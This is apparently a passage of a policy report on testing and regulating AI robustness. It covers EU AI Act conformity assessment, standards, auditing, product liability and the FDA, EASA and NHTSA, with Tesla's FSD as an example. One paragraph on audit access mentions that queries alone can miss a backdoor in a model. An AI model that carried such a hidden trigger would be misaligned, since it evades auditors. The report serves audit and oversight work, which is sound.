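The result then goes into the technical documentation, whose contents Annex IV of the Act prescribes. The company must describe the system and its version, the test data and their main characteristics, and the metrics it used to measure accuracy and robustness. It must also include "all test reports", dated and signed. The failure on portable machines therefore belongs in the file even if the company has since fixed it. The company must keep the file for ten years after it puts the product on the market. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council simplified the documentation duties of small and medium-sized companies and of some slightly larger ones.

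Buscemi and colleagues divide an assessor's checks into controls, which concern how the company and its product are organised, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. For Article 15 they list two controls, backup components and handover to a person, and five tests. In one test, engineers deliberately cause faults under realistic conditions to see whether the system copes. The list is useful for spotting gaps, but for most of the tests the assessor only has to confirm that the provider has carried them out or has a mechanism in place. A company whose classifier flagged 111 of 130 portable images would pass such a check, as would one whose classifier flagged 129, so the assessor also has to compare the result with the criterion.

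### Who checks the file

Article 43 determines whether anyone outside the company looks at the file before sale.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; then the provider may choose to do it |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
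| Products under Annex I that need outside assessment, such as the X-ray classifier | The notified body that assesses the product under its own law |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. For the X-ray classifier, it can inspect the training and test data. It can also demand more evidence, so it could ask for each of the 730 results and find the weakness on portable machines, even if the company had reported only the total. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only when nothing else is enough to establish compliance.

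A lender that develops its own credit-scoring model faces a much easier assessment, because its own staff carry it out. They check the lender's quality management, compare the technical file with the legal requirements, and confirm that development and monitoring match the file. The lender then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider sees the test results unless an authority asks for them.

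The Act allows biometric providers to assess themselves only if they follow suitable standards. As long as Europe has neither a harmonised standard on robustness nor Commission specifications in its place, these providers have to go to a notified body. Providers of hiring software can assess themselves with or without standards.

### After the sale

The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a plan in the technical file. The X-ray company's plan could include the audits in which radiologists re-read a sample of unflagged images. The hospital, as the deployer, must monitor the classifier according to the instructions for use and warn the company if it notices a risk.

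Providers must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days of learning about them. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only about breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law already has a system for reporting harm to patients.

Incident reports are a poor way to detect a loss of robustness. At a sensitivity of 0.95, the classifier misses 5 of every 100 pneumonia patients even when it works as promised. If its sensitivity drops to 0.85 at some hospital, it misses 15. Ten of those misses result from the drop, but a doctor who investigates any one of the 15 cannot tell whether the drop caused it. Only a count of missed cases, as in the audits, can reveal the drop.

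The authorities that inspect products on the market can demand the technical file and the data, and the source code if those are not enough. They can order the company to fix the product, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

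A change to the product can require a new conformity assessment. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company retrains the classifier on 2,000 portable images to produce version 2.2, it may not need a new assessment, provided the original file described this retraining and the tests that would follow. It should still repeat the tests on fixed machines, since the old results apply only to version 2.1. If the hospital makes a substantial modification itself, for instance by adapting the classifier to read children's X-rays, it becomes the provider under the Act and takes on all of a provider's duties.

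### Where the European standards stand

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system does not comply. Each standard comes with an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

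| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Listed on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry began on 7 May 2026 |
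| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

("prEN" marks a draft. In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on it.)

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, and it took effect in October through a Commission decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including how a provider controls and documents development. It mostly changes how the X-ray company organises its work. The standard sets no robustness tests, so the company could follow it perfectly and still sell a classifier that misses 15% of pneumonia cases on portable machines.

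Work on the standard that would cover those tests has had to start again. In November 2025, a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 of the EN 18229 series and combined accuracy and robustness in Part 2. The combined draft was still moving forward on 5 May 2026, judging by the stage dates in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the Serbian standards institute. But in the data sheet's July edition, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), the series has three parts, which cover only logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy and robustness reappeared as separate projects on 4 August. DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and lists robustness as Part 5, with no draft yet. None of these listings gives a reason for the split.

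DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a German edition of the draft dated January 2027. But its summary describes a standard on transparency, which is also the title in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. An engineer who orders it for robustness tests probably won't find them.

The new robustness part may not be ready in time. The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), went to public enquiry in 2025, so that standard took at least nine months to go from enquiry to listing. At the same speed, the robustness part would have to reach public enquiry by about February 2027 to be listed before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027. The X-ray company has until August 2028.

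The draft in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives more detail on deliberate attacks. It covers every item in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to "model flaws", and its chapter on testing has sections on adversarial tests, what the tester assumes the attacker knows, acceptance criteria, and events in a product's life that should trigger new tests. The drafters accept that nobody can eliminate all risks, and they let a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if the provider justifies the choice in its technical file. CEN and CENELEC plan to publish the final version in January 2027.

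According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the risk-management draft would require providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. The X-ray company would therefore have to explain why it tolerates a sensitivity of 0.92 but not 0.90, though it would still choose the figure itself.

### General or sector-specific standards?

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends requirements that apply across sectors as far as possible, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. The brief argues that a standard may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness in every AI system. It can still specify how a provider must choose its measures, and under what technical conditions the provider must test, monitor and report. Guidance alone would not be enough,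 because a document that contains only recommendations can't give anyone a presumption of compliance.

General standards also have practical advantages. Annex III covers uses as different as exam grading and border control, and a provider with an unusual product would wait years for a standard written for that product. A notified body that assesses several kinds of product could use the same terms for all of them.

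Tamponi and colleagues want each field to have its own standard beneath the general ones, because the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For software that reads CT scans, they might include differences in scanner make, radiation dose, patient size and other illnesses. For software that reads text, they include typing errors and changes of style. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission recognised the need for sector-specific rules, where appropriate, in its request to the standards bodies. They would also let companies share lessons from trials in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new products.

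Both sides accept general rules with additions, but they disagree about how much the additions should decide. A general standard could require the X-ray company to list foreseeable types of machine, justify its tolerance and report each type separately. Those requirements would have exposed the result on portable machines. But an inspector couldn't use them to judge whether a tolerance of 0.10 is too generous for pneumonia, and the presumption of compliance makes this gap more serious. If a company with a tolerance of 0.10 had followed every step of a purely procedural standard, the authority would have to prove that the product was inadequate. A vague standard could then leave patients worse off than no standard. The case for sector-specific additions is therefore strongest in fields such as chest X-rays, where many similar products exist and doctors know how much harm a missed case can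 do.

A draft standard on computer vision, prEN 18281, might be a compromise between general and sector-specific standards, because it covers a type of system rather than a sector. But it deals with accuracy, so it would solve only part of the problem. According to StandICT.eu, the new general part on accuracy isn't sector-specific either.

### Openness in writing the standards

Standards committees make choices that affect patients and borrowers but are hard for outsiders to follow. Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright restricts access to the finished standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions of robustness.

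In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation, identified in the European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission as Corporate Europe Observatory, complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had done too little to make the private bodies that write AI standards open, inclusive and accountable. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for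 AI* (2026).

Her suggestions don't bind the Commission. They are timely for robustness, because the committee has only just opened the new part and hasn't settled its contents. The procedure may also change, since the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation, as Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

### What auditors need

An audit is broader than a test. When a tester reports that the classifier flagged 690 of 730 cases, the auditor judges whether this is enough to support the claim made about the classifier. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what any method for auditing robustness should include. They found 2,890 records in the research literature, kept 74 and derived 43 requirements from them. Then 128 practitioners rated every requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements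 received strong support.

The practitioners also suggested a sensible 44th requirement, about external components and suppliers. The X-ray company might build its classifier on another firm's foundation model, and the hospital might buy its image-transfer software from a third firm. If either supplier releases an update, the 730 results may no longer describe how the system performs on the ward, even though the X-ray company has changed nothing.

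Nobody has yet tried the 44 requirements in real audits. The ratings show that practitioners find them relevant, but not that auditors who follow them catch more faulty products. A fair trial might give two groups of auditors the same products, some with known weaknesses, have only one group follow the requirements, and count how many of the faulty products each group catches.

How much auditors can find also depends on their access. With black-box access, they can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access may add code, documentation, data and the company's internal test results.

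In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system. White-box access to the model's internals lets auditors run stronger attacks and examine more closely how the model reaches its answers. Outside-the-box access, to information such as training data records, helps them decide where to look. For example, queries alone are likely to miss a backdoor because the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, but records of where the training data came from could point to it.

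An auditor with only black-box access would discover the X-ray classifier's weakness on portable machines if they thought to collect enough portable images. With the company's internal results, they could see it in a table. With the training data, they might notice that portable images came mostly from very sick patients and suspect, before running any test, that the classifier had learned a shortcut.

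Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access to their models and data. The parameters are valuable, the images belong to patients, and a leaked model is easier to attack. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or using software that lets them run tests without copying anything. Under the AI Act, a notified body can inspect the data from the start but gets the parameters only when other means have failed. That order seems right for detecting distribution shift. An auditor with 730 new X-rays and black-box access will learn more about how the model will perform at the next hospital than one with the parameters and no new images. The order is less suitable for products that face determined attackers, because the strongest tests of those products often need the parameters from the beginning.

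### How good results can mislead

A company can produce misleading evidence without falsifying anything, for example by choosing a favourable metric after seeing the results. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 at a new hospital, and the company lowers the alarm threshold until the sensitivity reaches 0.94. The specificity falls to 0.55. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them with pneumonia, the classifier now finds two more sick patients and raises about 140 more false alarms. If the company reports only the sensitivity, the change looks like an improvement. An assessor can prevent this by requiring both figures at the threshold stated in the claim.

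Test conditions can be too narrow without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital supplied 800 pneumonia X-rays, and the software rejected 70 as unreadable before the model scored the other 730. If the model flagged 690, it caught 94.5% of the images it scored but 86% of those supplied. Leaving out the 70 is fair only if the system sends such images to a radiologist at once, and the report should still state how many there were. Assessors should ask how many cases entered the test, how many dropped out, and why.

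The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. A company might test version 2.1, retrain it a month later on the same data to fix a small fault, and keep the old report. The repeated training runs on tissue images showed that two models from the same procedure can differ by several percentage points at a new hospital. Changing the alarm threshold or the program that resizes the images can have a similar effect. A simple protection is to record digital fingerprints of the model, its settings and the surrounding software in the test report. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can then compute the fingerprints of the hospital's copy and check that they match those in the report.

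If engineers test one candidate after another on the same 730 X-rays and submit the best, they gradually fit the product to that hospital, and the test is no longer independent. The test reports in the technical file should reveal this if the company files all of them.

Self-assessment makes each of these failures more likely to go unnoticed. A lender might honestly report an excellent result from a random split of old customers, even though its model would do far worse on a new group, as happened with the home-equity loans in TableShift. The lender's own staff assess the file, and they may share the developers' assumptions and their interest in launching on time. An authority might look at the file only after complaints, when the model has already turned down thousands of people.

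An outside assessor is an improvement but also has a conflict of interest, because the company chooses and pays the notified body. A stronger safeguard would be a test set that the company never sees. An authority could collect X-rays from several hospitals, run each product on them and publish the results by type of X-ray machine. It would have to limit the number of attempts and replace the images regularly, because companies could otherwise learn from repeated scores. This testing would cost public money, but one collection could serve every pneumonia classifier on the market.

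### Test records in court

The same records may matter years later if a patient sues. The EU has had common rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states must write the new version, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software and covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Companies that sell a product under their own brand are liable for injuries from a defect even if they were not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

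If the X-ray company starts selling version 2.1 in 2027, the liability rules will apply to every copy, including those that the AI Act's transitional rules exempt from Article 15.

Suppose the company sells version 2.1 without fixing the weakness on portable machines. The classifier misses a patient's pneumonia on a portable X-ray, a radiologist reads the image a day late, and the patient suffers lasting lung damage. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

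Patients rarely have the evidence for this, so the directive helps them. If a patient shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the table with 111 flagged cases out of 130. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. From August 2028, Article 15 could be such a requirement for new products. For a version sold before then, the patient would have to rely on medical-device law instead. The company can rebut either presumption.

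The test results could even affect whether the patient can prove causation. The classifier missed 14.6% of pneumonia cases on portable machines and 3.5% on fixed ones. If it had worked equally well on both, it would have missed only about a quarter as many portable cases, so there is roughly a 76% chance that this patient's case was among the extra ones. A court might instead compare the result with the company's own limit, under which it may miss 8%. The chance is then about 45%, which is less than half. A threshold that an engineer chose for a test could therefore help decide a lawsuit. (The calculation assumes that pneumonia is no harder to see in patients who need a portable machine, and national courts differ in how much weight they give to such statistics.)

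A good test result helps the company but doesn't protect it completely. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, but a court can still find that its product was less safe than patients were entitled to expect. National laws may allow a company to escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak here, because Zech and colleagues published evidence of such shortcuts in 2018, so any developer could have known to test for them.

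Disclosure might tempt some companies to test less, so that they have fewer bad results to disclose. The AI Act limits that temptation by requiring tests and reports for high-risk systems. A missing report could be a breach of the Act, and might help the patient more than a bad result would. The company's best protection is to find the weakness, fix it, and keep a record of both.

The directive doesn't compensate people who only lose money. ActuIA contrasts the directive's rules on injury with the case of an AI agent from the bank JPMorgan, whose customers bear the financial losses the agent causes. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI more generally, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new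 European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring such rules back. For now, a borrower whom a fragile credit model wrongly turned down would have to look for a remedy elsewhere, for example in national law on negligence or discrimination.

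## How do regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars test robustness?

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars mostly judge companies' evidence that AI is robust rather than testing it themselves. The American medical regulator reviews a company's test results before the product goes on sale. Europe's aviation agency wants a detailed description of the conditions a system may encounter, and data that cover them. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates if something goes wrong. All three sectors were assessing safety evidence long before the AI Act, so their experience gives some idea of what the Act's procedures can achieve.

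### Medical devices: reading the company's tests

To sell the X-ray classifier in the United States, the company would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. FDA reviewers study the company's test results and can demand more, but they don't normally run the product on their own images.

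In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. The 67-page draft covers a device's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025), including what an application should contain and how companies should design, deploy and maintain the product, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It advises companies to keep test data independent of training data, report results for subgroups of patients, and plan for changes in the data after launch.

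These are recommendations, and they are still a draft. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance that it will publish if it has the resources. The X-ray company could follow the draft now, and a reviewer might ask for much of what it describes anyway. But the company can't cite a final version to show that it has done what the FDA wants.

### Updates agreed in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA. If a company finds that its device performs poorly on images from portable X-ray machines, fixing the problem would require another review, which gives the company a reason not to fix it. A company can avoid this by describing future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time, as the law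 firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA has finished its guidance on these plans, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects. For version 2.1 of the classifier, they might look like this.

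1. The company will retrain the model on more images from portable machines. The intended use and the alarm threshold will stay the same.
2. It will test each new version on at least 730 new pneumonia X-rays per type of machine, from hospitals that supplied no training data. It will release the version only if the whole 95% interval for sensitivity lies above 0.92 on both types and specificity is at least 0.67.
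3. The main benefit is that the classifier misses fewer very ill patients. The main risk is that it gets worse on fixed machines, which is why the company will test those too.

This is a robustness claim for products that don't exist yet. It also forces the company to choose its acceptance criteria before it can know the results. The AI Act treats changes planned in the original assessment similarly.

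A badly written plan could let a product get slowly worse. If the plan allowed each update to lose up to 0.01 of sensitivity compared with the previous version, five updates could lower sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.90 without breaking the plan. The company should therefore compare every update with fixed limits, as in the example, or with version 2.1.

### Studies of cleared devices and recalls

Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices allowed onto the market from 2015 to 2020 in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021). For 126 of the devices, the summaries described only retrospective tests, which use data from patients whose treatment is already over. None of the 54 devices that the researchers rated as high-risk had a prospective test, which uses data from new patients as they arrive. For 93 of the 130, the summary didn't report testing at more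 than one site.

The tests were also fairly small. Of the 71 devices whose summaries gave the number of cases, half were tested on 300 or fewer. If half of 300 patients are sick, a test can measure an overall sensitivity of 0.95 to within about 3.5 percentage points, but 300 patients are far too few to give separate results for each of five makes of X-ray machine.

The main limit of this study is that a public summary can leave out tests that the FDA saw, so the true number of devices tested at several sites is probably higher than 37. Still, a hospital that wants to know how a product might perform on its own patients has to rely largely on public information. The study also covers only devices from 2020 or earlier, and companies may have become more careful since then. But the losses in performance that Zech and colleagues measured between hospitals had been public since 2018, and most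 of these summaries didn't show that the company had looked for them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Branden Lee and colleagues, counts recalls among the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these recalls. Around 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

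An American "recall" can be a software correction that leaves the device in the hospital, so some of the 182 recalls may not have been withdrawals. Recent devices have had little time to be recalled, so the figure of 60 out of 950 understates how many will eventually be recalled. A company that checks its product carefully may also recall it more often than one that doesn't. The link between recalls and missing validation doesn't prove that better tests would have prevented the recalls, because devices with and without validation may differ in other ways.

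The number of recalls is an even poorer guide to robustness because, as with incident reports, nobody can tell from a single missed case that a device's sensitivity has fallen. Recalls would be rare if devices were robust, but also if nobody was measuring.

### Aircraft: describing every condition

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs before passengers fly in them. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that the "introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations." Engineers can trace each line of conventional aviation software back to a written requirement, but nobody can do this with a trained network's parameters. EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data and the training process as well as about the finished model.

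Robustness testing starts with the operating domain. EASA calls the conditions in which the whole system must work the "operational domain", and those in which the learned component must work the "operational design domain". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) quotes EASA as saying that the operational design domain also provides "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) write in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that engineers usually describe a self-driving car's domain through traffic scenarios. For aircraft, they propose describing it through the parameters of the data, such as altitude and speed.

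The applicant then has to show that its data cover the domain without gaps. One way is to divide the domain into small boxes and count the data in each. For example, a camera system that finds the runway during landing, similar to an example in EASA's 2024 concept paper, might depend on five parameters: distance, vertical angle, sideways angle, light and visibility. If engineers divide each into ten ranges, they get 100,000 boxes and need 2 million images to put 20 in each. A sixth parameter with ten values, such as runway surface type, raises this to 20 million.

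Some boxes in the grid represent physically impossible conditions, and simulators can help to fill others. The grid is more useful for finding gaps in the data than for proving safety, because having data in a box doesn't show that the system works there. If the system makes no errors on 20 independent images from a box, its failure rate there could still be almost 14%.

It would have helped the X-ray company for that reason. Two types of machine, five makes, three age groups and two kinds of ward make only 60 boxes. An engineer who filled in the table would have noticed that hardly any healthy patients had portable X-rays before anyone tested the classifier. But a grid can only reveal gaps in the parameters it lists, so the engineer would have had to think of including the type of machine.

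EASA also asks for evidence on three properties of the model. Generalisation means that performance in training carries over to new data from the operating domain. Stability means that small changes to the training data or the input have little effect. The third property is robustness, which EASA defines more narrowly than usual, as behaviour in unusual or adverse conditions. The requirement about training data is a good addition to an ordinary test, because identical training runs can produce models that perform very differently in a new hospital. If a company trains its model five times and one version does badly on new data, an inspector should ask why before accepting the other four.

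### Rules and a standard still in draft

The concept paper isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the AI Act. EASA has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, though they don't apply directly to aircraft. The proposal is meant to create a general framework that EASA can later extend to other parts of aviation. Its requirements don't depend on the technology a company uses, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

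Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Judging by the list in EASA's terms of reference, the work could eventually affect rules on areas ranging from pilot licences to ground handling. In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third version of the concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and systems that operate with no person present. Comments on that version closed on 12 August.

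Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to go with the rules. The committee presented the draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* in August 2025. The first vote had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

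The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation engineers rank functions from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Companies can use the standard only for levels C to E. A level C failure would reduce safety margins or give the crew noticeably more work. A network that alone guided a plane onto the runway in fog would rank above level C, so a company couldn't use this standard to get it approved, however good its test results were.

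This limit is sensible because nobody yet knows how to produce enough evidence for such a network. Article 15 of the AI Act has no similar limit. The Act bans some uses of AI, but not on the grounds that they are too dangerous for the available tests.

It is hard to know whether EASA's approach works, because few learned components have safety-critical jobs in passenger aircraft and there are no accident statistics for them comparable to those for recalls or car crashes. Aviation's excellent safety record reflects the performance of conventional software and people. EASA's method is the most thorough of the three regulators', but the agency has the least experience of how systems approved this way behave.

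### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards and order a recall. For example, Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026. On the same day, NHTSA started to examine how Tesla had certified the car, including whether Tesla had treated some standards as inapplicable, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

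An older investigation is more informative about robustness. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Cameras work poorly in glare, fog and dust, so Tesla added a distribution shift detector, which is software meant to detect when the view is poor and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

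NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes with the same problem, and in each, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

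The same glare can therefore make both the driving software and its failure detector fail. Suppose the driving software fails to detect the car ahead in 1 of 100 encounters with strong glare, and the detector misses 1 in 10 such failures. If the two fail independently, an unnoticed failure occurs once in 1,000 encounters. If the detector fails whenever the driving software does, it occurs once in 100. A company that tests the two parts separately and multiplies their failure rates would then underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

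A warning can also come too late to help. At 65 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard travels about 104 metres before stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver needs the warning at least 3.6 seconds before the expected collision. A useful acceptance criterion would therefore set a minimum warning time as well as counting warnings.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024. The next day it began developing an update to the detection software. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Anyone judging the software by its crashes has the same problem, because a crash is evidence only about the version the car was running.

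The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Even with a complete count, calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles that cars drove in poor visibility with the software on.

In March, NHTSA moved its Tesla FSD investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026). It has raised concerns but has not concluded that the software is defective.

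Outsiders can learn little from the crash reports. Tesla redacted the reasons in reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars stood still in a live lane with driver assistance on, and a Dutch file is also sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described the same obstacle in November. The reports show that the software was on, but the redactions keep readers from learning whether it caused the crashes.

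### Why miles driven aren't enough

Car companies often defend their software with the number of miles it has driven. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics, citing an investigation by Reuters. Whether or not Tesla's figures are misleading, such comparisons easily go wrong because crash rates depend on where the miles are driven. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in towns, and drive equally far on both. They average 2.5 crashes per million miles. Software with the same rates on each type of road, but with 90% of its miles on motorways, averages 1.3, so it looks almost twice as safe even though it is no safer.

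Even a fair comparison needs an enormous number of miles, because fatal crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did the calculation for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016), with an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, it would have to drive this far without a single death:

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

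A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles, because the test must distinguish between two similar fatality rates. If engineers change the software during testing, the early miles will have tested a version that is no longer in use.

A company with millions of customers can collect miles much faster. If 3.2 million cars each drove ten miles a day with the software on, they would pass 275 million miles in nine days. But the customers would then be the test subjects. And if a driver supervises the software, the miles measure how well the two perform together, so they can't show how the software would perform alone.

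The overall death rate can also hide a lack of robustness. Suppose 1% of miles involve glare, fog or dust, and the software is ten times as deadly there as elsewhere. The overall death rate would be only 9% higher than if the software were equally safe in all conditions, and nobody could detect that difference without many billions of miles. Testers would learn far more about this weakness from a few hundred staged approaches to a parked car with a low sun behind it.

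### UN rules and the safety case

Many countries outside the United States follow vehicle rules that they negotiate at the United Nations. Under these, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver looks away. It contains something that Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't, a numerical threshold. If a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is

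$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before the brakes act. If the difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of just under 12 metres.

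Lawmakers could write this threshold because the physics of braking is the same for every car. There is no comparable formula for how many cases of pneumonia a classifier may miss. The braking formula is useless if the sensors can't detect the other car, so the regulation separately requires makers to deal with conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The car might slow down, for example, or hand control back to the driver. NHTSA is investigating how well Tesla's FSD handles such conditions, although FSD is a different kind of system because its driver must watch the road all the time.

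City traffic has too many situations to cover with a list of formulas, so the UN's approach to automated driving in general relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. A company might claim that its robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in one named city, below 50 km/h and without snow. It divides this claim into smaller ones, such as "the car detects heavy rain in time to stop safely", until each is small enough to support with evidence. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks, public roads and an audit of how the company manages safety. After approval, the company must keep monitoring its cars and report what it finds.

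A safety case is useful because it shows how the evidence fits together. A million simulated miles in heavy rain support a claim that a car is safe in such rain only if simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does, so the safety case should include a claim that it does. An assessor can then challenge the weakest step in the argument rather than be swayed by the amount of evidence.

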